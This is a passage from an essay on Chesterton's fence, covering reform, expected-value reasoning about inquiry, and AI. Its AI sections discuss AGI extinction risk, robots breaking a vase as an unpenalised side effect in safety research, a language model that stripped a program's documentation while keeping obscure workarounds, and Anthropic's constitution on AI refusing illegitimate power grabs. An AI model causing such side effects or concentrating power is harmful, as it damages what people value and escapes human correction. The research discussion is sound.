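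Kaufman adds that he often meets this in complex computer systems. Reading the original design documents is useful, but one also has to look at how a component fits into the system today. A commenter cited Hyrum's law, a programmers' maxim that once software has enough users, somebody will depend on every behavior they can observe, whatever its makers promised. Another remembered an old engineering program in which a programmer had left a desperate note beside a loop, saying they didn't know what it was for but had tried removing it and everything broke.

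A reformer of institutions then has to ask who relies on the rule now, including people it was never meant for. This is often easier to find out than what a dead legislator wanted, and the question also applies to things nobody designed, like the family in Chesterton's own chapter. It can still miss a good deal because, as a reader of Armstrong's post observed, the better a thing does its job, the less useful it looks. Good locks seem unnecessary because the householder never sees the thief who tried the door and left.

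A programmer on LessWrong who maintains code dating back to about 1993 thinks it is worth checking for odd consequences before deleting any part that seems useless. More often than not, the programmer finds none, because the original reason for the code no longer applies.

### Fences with bad defenders

Readers of Armstrong's thread pointed to Katja Grace for a stronger version of the rule, in which a fence may deserve to stay even though nobody can give a good reason for it. Under this version, a reformer who asks why the fence is there and gets a nonsensical answer is not necessarily justified in removing it. Her September 2015 post, which has one point on GreaterWrong, is about breaking Chesterton's fence "in the presence of bull".

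The idea is sound within limits. A bad reason counts against a practice only if the people who give it would have known a good one if it existed. The Fijians who warned of shark skin had no way to know about birth defects, so their answer was almost no evidence against the practice. But if a committee wrote a regulation last year and its members can defend it only with slogans, that is fairly good evidence that they had no better reason.

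But a poor excuse can also hide a worse motive. One of Armstrong's critics noted that many of liberalism's targets, such as slavery and aristocracy, are easy to explain because they served the interests of the powerful. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter raised what he called an easy Marxist objection, in which a powerful man whom nobody liked put up the fence, and everyone wants it gone now that he has lost power. He answered that this only pushes the question back, because we still have to ask why the man wanted the fence badly enough to build it. That is true, but the answer may be that it benefited him. Once the reformer knows that, and has checked that nobody else has come to depend on the fence, she can take it down.

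### Putting fences back

Many readers dislike the rule because it seems to favour whatever exists. DirectedEvolution's *Tearing down the Chesterton's Fence principle* (August 2020) is the highest-scoring post with the fence in its title on GreaterWrong's list, which ends in May 2024. The usual complaint, as one LessWrong commenter makes it, is that a literal reading of the rule would give the most protection to the most mysterious customs.

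*Things have reasons*, a blog post from March 2025, interprets Chesterton's rule without this tilt. It argues that someone deciding whether to change something should weigh the strongest arguments for changing it against the strongest arguments for leaving it alone. The rule helps find the arguments for leaving it alone, because they include the original reasons for the arrangement, though those reasons may turn out to be bad. On this view, neither side starts with the burden of proof. The post recommends that anyone who must have a bias lean towards change, since the status quo "always has a leg up".

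In September 2025, Jason Crawford's *Chesterton's Missing Fence* applied the rule to people who want to restore what others have removed. Crawford imagines a reformer who comes to a spot where a fence once stood, can't see why anyone removed it, and blames its removal for all our problems. By Chesterton's logic, this reformer should learn what trouble the fence caused before rebuilding it, and may then find that a hedge or a sign would do the job better.

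Commenters gave the example of close-knit communities. They argued that people who long for these communities tend to forget how much they pry into their members' lives, and how many members left for the city when they could. Another commenter replied that leaving a community is easier than joining or founding one, so we may well have ended up with fewer than we want. Both could be right. Knowing why people left is a reason to build the next community differently, but it doesn't prove that we have the right number now.

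A programmer extended Chesterton's fence to features that were never built. A predecessor may have considered a feature and rejected it for good reasons without writing them down, so the next programmer adds it and discovers the problem. Someone replied that at their last workplace, predecessors mostly hadn't thought of the feature, and that programmers can usually try a change and undo it.

The strongest reply to Crawford was that adding and removing carry different risks. Taking down a fence may let in a flood or an army, whereas leaving a gap only forgoes a possible benefit, and anyone who wants to build a wall needs a positive reason anyway. The commenter added that a missing fence is no evidence that there shouldn't be one, so the builder should go and see. This seems right about a wall in a field, which the builder can pull down next week, but it is less convincing for laws and institutions.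 People soon depend on a new subsidy, much as Kaufman's second floor came to depend on the stud, and removing it later may be harder than never introducing it. The NHS, Armstrong's favourite example of a fallen fence, was largely a new structure of this kind.

The decision should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it, and these vary too much from case to case for a general rule about adding or removing.

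### What it is worth paying to look

A simple calculation with invented numbers makes this more exact. Suppose that removing a fence would gain *b*, because keeping it is a burden. Alexei points out in *Alexei's Shortform* that an object takes up space and needs repair, and that a rule demands attention. With probability *p*, however, the fence is preventing a loss *L*, which is larger than *b*. An inquiry takes effort worth *c* and establishes for certain whether the fence is preventing that loss.

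A reformer who removes the fence without inquiring can expect *b* − *pL*. One who keeps it gets 0. One who inquires first removes it only if it turns out to be useless, and can expect (1 − *p*)*b* − *c*.

With *b* = 10, the results are as follows.

| Chance the fence is useful (*p*) | Loss if it is (*L*) | Remove without looking | Keep | Inquire first | Inquiry pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
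| 0.2 | 100 | −10 | 0 | 8 − *c* | 8 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 9.8 − *c* | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 8 − *c* | 1 |

In the first row, removing the fence blindly is the worst choice unless the effort of inquiry exceeds 18, and even a laborious inquiry is worthwhile. The second row is more like the programmer's old code, where most searches find nothing, so the reformer should look briefly and then delete. In the third row, the fence is as likely to be useful as in the first, but someone can put it back before much damage is done, so a long investigation again has little point. Alexei adds that if something breaks after you remove a fence, that will probably remind you what the fence was for. Learning this way does little damage in the third row but may do 100 in the first.

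Investigating the fence is most useful when *p* equals *b*/*L*, here one in ten, because keeping the fence and removing it blindly are then equally good. Someone already confident either way has less to gain from investigating.

The calculation overstates the value of inquiry by assuming that it always finds the answer. Suppose instead that in the first row it finds only half of the uses that exist, and that the reformer removes the fence whenever it finds none. Her expected value is then −1 − *c*, which is worse than leaving the fence alone, even if *c* is zero.

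## AI systems acting on incomplete models of society

AI raises the problem of incomplete inquiry in two ways. The people who build AI systems are changing a society they only partly understand. An AI system that rewrites a program or runs an office procedure also makes reforms, using only its objective and its data. Some writers on these problems name Chesterton's fence, but most make similar arguments without naming it.

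### The builders as reformers

In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post on the meta-fence, one reader agreed that removing a fence almost never makes society collapse, at least when the fence is in any real danger of removal. The reader also doubted the warning that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can do, will destroy the world unless someone programs its goals with tremendous care. Armstrong answered that we have rather more experience of removing fences people cling to than of programming an AGI's goals.

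A track record supports a forecast only for cases like the ones in the record. Armstrong's answer therefore removes a reason for ignoring the warning about AGI, but it doesn't show that the warning is true. His optimism about reform also relied on markets and democracies correcting their mistakes. Another reader had remarked that if you remove a useful fence, the system may correct itself by removing you, and someone replied that almost everyone is then happy. That kind of correction needs survivors who can notice the mistake and reverse it, and the warning is that AGI may leave none.

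Alexander made a related point, again without naming the fence, at the end of *Book Review*, his 2017 piece on James Scott. Scott often calls the planners' excesses "rationalism", and Alexander thinks the planners and the LessWrong rationalists have more in common than the word, since both hope that general skills will work in many fields. He doubts that they will where people have spent centuries gathering metis, so he is wary of rationalists who branch into self-help. He is more hopeful about their work on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, because no community has spent centuries gathering metis about such threats.

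Alexander is right that AI risk researchers displace nobody. But there is no metis about extinction because nobody can learn from it and try again, as a farmer can after a failed crop. His remark also covers only the study of AI risk. People who build AI for hospitals and tax offices are entering places where plenty of metis already exists and could be lost.

On 1 April 2017, about two weeks after the review, Alexander published *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex. The post is presented as a Chesterton manuscript that a reader found in an Oxford library. It responds to Maciej Cegłowski, who runs a bookmarking website and had dismissed the fear of superintelligent machines as an idea that eats smart people. Cegłowski had compared such a machine to a genie from folklore, and the mock Chesterton replies that inventors have already outdone the flying carpets of the Arabian Nights.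 Cegłowski also expected complex minds to have complex motives, but the mock Chesterton argues that any villager enjoys a dozen things, while a genius like Newton devotes his life to one or two. When Cegłowski complains that people who worry about AI neglect the poor, the mock Chesterton lists their donations to fight malaria.

Alexander wrote in Chesterton's voice but never mentioned the fence, Chesterton's rule about reform. He said in the comments that he felt "kind of bad" because the real Chesterton would have been totally against all of this. One reader was less sure, since the lines about humility and rebellious tools sounded like things Chesterton believed. Another thought Chesterton would have accepted that such machines were possible but hated the pursuit of efficiency behind them.

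Joe Carlsmith's March 2024 essay *On green* explicitly names the fence. Carlsmith, a philosopher, uses the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering to stand for attitudes to the world. Blue is knowledge, black is power, and green is something like respect for nature and for what already exists. One of his model advocates of green is the novelist Ursula Le Guin, whose wizard Ged learns at school that he must not change one pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow. This is stricter than Chesterton's rule, under which Ged would only need to know what the pebble is for. Carlsmith hears the same warning when people describe AI research as summoning a demon.

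Carlsmith also presents a strong version of the opposing view, from a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a sorcerer wants to cast a spell that would let him remake the world without poverty or death. The sorcerer says that wizards talk about equilibrium exactly when they don't want to bother. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, and thinks green is too reverent towards the status quo. But the spell, which stands for AGI, would also put one unaccountable person in charge of everything. A sorcerer can understand plague well but know very little about his own spell, and the builders of AI are in a similar position.

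### A vase on the way to the door

An AI system can destroy something valuable without any grand plan. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a robot asked to move a box when there is a vase in its path. If the robot's objective scores only the position of the box, breaking the vase doesn't lower its score, so a robot that does its job perfectly may go straight through the vase.

Governments have also caused harm by acting on incomplete models of society. *Book Review* retells James Scott's account of the French door-and-window tax, which let an assessor estimate the size of a house by counting its openings from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

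Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general rule. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that side effects will be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. This is a presumption in favour of what exists, though the passage doesn't mention Chesterton's fence. The naive way to program this presumption is to penalise the robot for any difference between the world's present and initial states. Such a robot would also resist changes made by nature or other people.

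Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to improve on this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* by having the robot consider how the room came to be as it is. They don't invoke Chesterton, but they share his premise that people like us have shaped what we find. If people have been walking through a room and the vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been taking care to avoid it.

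Their algorithm supposes that a woman called Alice acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived. It assumes that she usually, but not always, chose the actions that served her preferences. It represents those preferences as a list of weights, *θ*, on features such as the number of broken vases. The robot sees only the final state, *s*₀, and looks for the weights that make this state most probable:

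*θ*\* = argmax ln *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*).

The algorithm finds *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in *s*₀. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of Alice's inferred preferences and the task she set.

A simpler case with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose four equally short routes cross the room and three of them go over the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, it has a one in four chance of surviving each crossing. If she does care, it always survives. An intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by 4 after one crossing and by 64 after three. If the vase stood in a corner that no route touched, the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares from its survival, even after a thousand crossings.

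A custom's survival counts in its favour according to how many real chances people had to break it, and its age is only a rough guide to that number. In one of the experiments, the vase stood directly in the robot's path but nowhere near Alice's. The algorithm inferred almost no preference about the vase, and the robot broke it. When the researchers left the robot unsure where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she might have walked into the vase, and went round it.

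Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two penalties, one for any departure from the initial state and one for putting other states out of reach. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot with the first penalty immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing. In another room, the train ran on batteries from a supply that nobody restocked. Both penalties counted using a battery as damage, so the robots let the train stop unless their task was to keep it running. The new algorithm used the evidence that a battery was gone and the train was still running, and its robot delivered the last battery.

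But it did so for a partly mistaken reason. A dislike of batteries explained the state of the room almost as well as a liking for running trains, so the algorithm attributed both to Alice. A robot with those weights might throw out batteries that had no train to go in. Like Chesterton's reformer, a robot can find a reason that explains the evidence and still be wrong.

These experiments took place in tiny simulated rooms, where the researchers had supplied the laws of motion and written the list of features by hand. If the list had no entry for vases, the robot could learn nothing about them from an intact vase. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the air, but no human action put it there, so a method that looks for traces of human choice will miss this preference. They think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems.

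In another essay, Carlsmith explains why a small omission may do more harm as systems grow stronger. A slightly wrong objective may rank familiar options in roughly the same way as the right one. But a powerful optimiser searches many more options, and the one that scores highest on the wrong objective may score badly on the right one. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that every small error is fatal, but he cites high modernism as a case of people giving in to abstraction and neglecting something messier. The Prussian foresters, who maximised timber, fit that description.

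### Code nobody can explain

Programmers already give AI systems code whose purpose is unclear. In June 2026, programmers debated Chesterton's fence in a Hacker News thread on stephantul's *From Chesterton's fence to Chesterton's gap*. One of them had let a language model write a map screen for an app. The screen used so much memory that the app kept shutting down, and about a week of attempted repairs took the code from 2,500 lines to more than 4,000. The programmer then asked the model to make the code smaller and better. It removed nearly all the documentation but kept the awkward workarounds, which by then were impossible to understand. The programmer discarded the code and rewrote the screen in a day and a half. Fixing the memory problem took two lines of code, and the solution was the first result in a search.

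The model had left the fences standing and taken down the signs, even though a good explanation had been in print all along. Another programmer replied that asking for smaller code leads to this, and that narrower requests work well. This is only one anecdote, and the person who told it still finds language models incredibly helpful.

Another commenter in the thread says that prompting an AI to build a custom tool now takes them less time than evaluating somebody else's. This comment is more troubling for anyone who hopes AI will make reformers better informed. If AI reduces the effort of building more than the effort of understanding, people will replace things they would once have had to study, even though studying them has also become easier.

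Some programmers thought good tests could replace knowing why code was written a certain way. If whoever fixed a bug also wrote a test for it, a rewrite that brings the bug back will fail the test, even if nobody remembers why the odd line was there. This works for software, at least for the uses that someone noticed and wrote a test for, but a town has no such test to run before it abolishes a rule.

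### The clerk who can refuse

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its model Claude, contains a much larger example. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith; Carlsmith also wrote *On green*. One passage uses reasoning similar to Chesterton's fence without naming it. It argues that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refused, the attempt failed. If AI systems can do the work instead, this check disappears.

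Clerks' ability to refuse an outrageous order seems to be an important check that nobody planned. States hired clerks to process forms, and the ability to refuse came with them. A reformer who wants to replace the clerks with software can ask why the office has them and correctly learn that they process forms. Like the Tukanoan mother, she will have found a real use but missed the more important one, which is that clerks can disobey.

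Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This would restore part of the check that the clerks provided. But copies of one model would probably judge a case more alike than clerks would, and whoever retrained the model could change all the copies at once.

The document also considers laws written without capable AI in mind. In those cases, Claude can ask what the existing checks protect against, such as officials who abuse their power or escape accountability, and can give weight to that protection even where no law requires it. The same question is the right one to ask about Kaufman's stud. These passages describe the company's aims, not Claude's actual behavior.

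### A thousand towns at once

AI should make Chesterton's duty to inquire much easier to fulfil. A system that can read all of a town's minutes, court records and old newspapers could do in an hour the research that took the reformer in the parish archive a month. It might also compare thousands of villages and find that those with an unploughed field had better harvests, a pattern no villager could have seen. Some customs that now look pointless would then turn out to have reasons, and reformers could remove others with more confidence.

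Much of what keeps institutions going is not in any record. *Book Review* gives the example of the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt a business by doing exactly what the rules require. The business normally depends on informal habits that the rule book leaves out, so an AI system that learned about the business from its manuals would lack information needed to run it.

How much this matters depends on the share of uses the search can find. In the first row of the earlier calculation, where a fence has a one in five chance of preventing a large loss, a search that costs nothing is better than leaving the fence alone only if it finds more than about 56% of the uses. Reading every archive in the country won't find that many if half the uses were never written down. Such a search may even do harm, because a report based on a million documents looks more conclusive than one based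 on a person's month in the archive.

An AI system can also ask people, and Anthropic's document recommends this over acting alone. In its example, Claude finds evidence during a task that the business it is working for is committing a massive fraud. Claude may not know what legitimate reasons could explain the evidence, who else is aware of it, or whether someone is already investigating. It often can't check, wait or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. So if Claude can't see an innocent explanation from within one conversation, that is weak evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic concludes that Claude should keep "a strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior" for now, and expects to relax this as ways of sharing context and checking claims improve. The document also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

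This presumption rests on Claude's poor information, not on the age of the convention. Anthropic also gives scale as a reason for caution, because one error can recur across many conversations and be harder to correct. Suppose, for example, that a thousand towns have the same rule. Removing it gains each town 10, but there is a one in five chance that the rule prevents a loss of 100. A system that removes the rule everywhere at once would cause an expected net loss of 10 per town, or 10,000 in all.

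If the rule is useful in all of the towns or in none, trying one town first and continuing only if nothing goes wrong is far better, with an expected gain of about 8,000. But if local conditions make the rule useful in some towns and useless in others, the system learns nothing about the other towns from the first trial. That trial will go well four times in five, and the system will then go on to the other 999 towns, so the expected result is a loss of about 8,000.

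A trial therefore protects against an error that all the towns share, but only local knowledge protects against errors that they don't share. The trial also works only if the harm shows up before the other towns follow. If the harm were as slow as some of the damage from badly prepared manioc, all thousand towns would have changed their rules before anyone fell ill.

Carlsmith's *On green* considers whether these worries will fade as AI systems learn more. In the essay, Chesterton's fence explains green in terms of blue, the colour of knowledge, as a reminder that we may not know enough. If green were only that, a mind that knew enough could drop it. Carlsmith grants that the need for green may shrink somewhat, but he suspects that people with great power and knowledge will need its virtues all the more.

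In the comments on *On green*, one reader who dislikes green saw no reason why a mind that is good at working out what is useful should need a special attitude to do so. Another replied that people who appreciate green are more likely to respect Chesterton's fences and to act in ways that others can trust. The second reader also thought adopting the attitude is often useful even if you can't yet see why, but that argument alone would justify almost any attitude.

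The same reader argued more convincingly that green matters most in a world with other minds, and that a single actor in an otherwise mindless universe would need it much less. Other people plan around existing arrangements and change their plans when the arrangements change. A system could therefore know everything about a town and soon be wrong, as the French treasury was when people responded to its window tax by having fewer windows.
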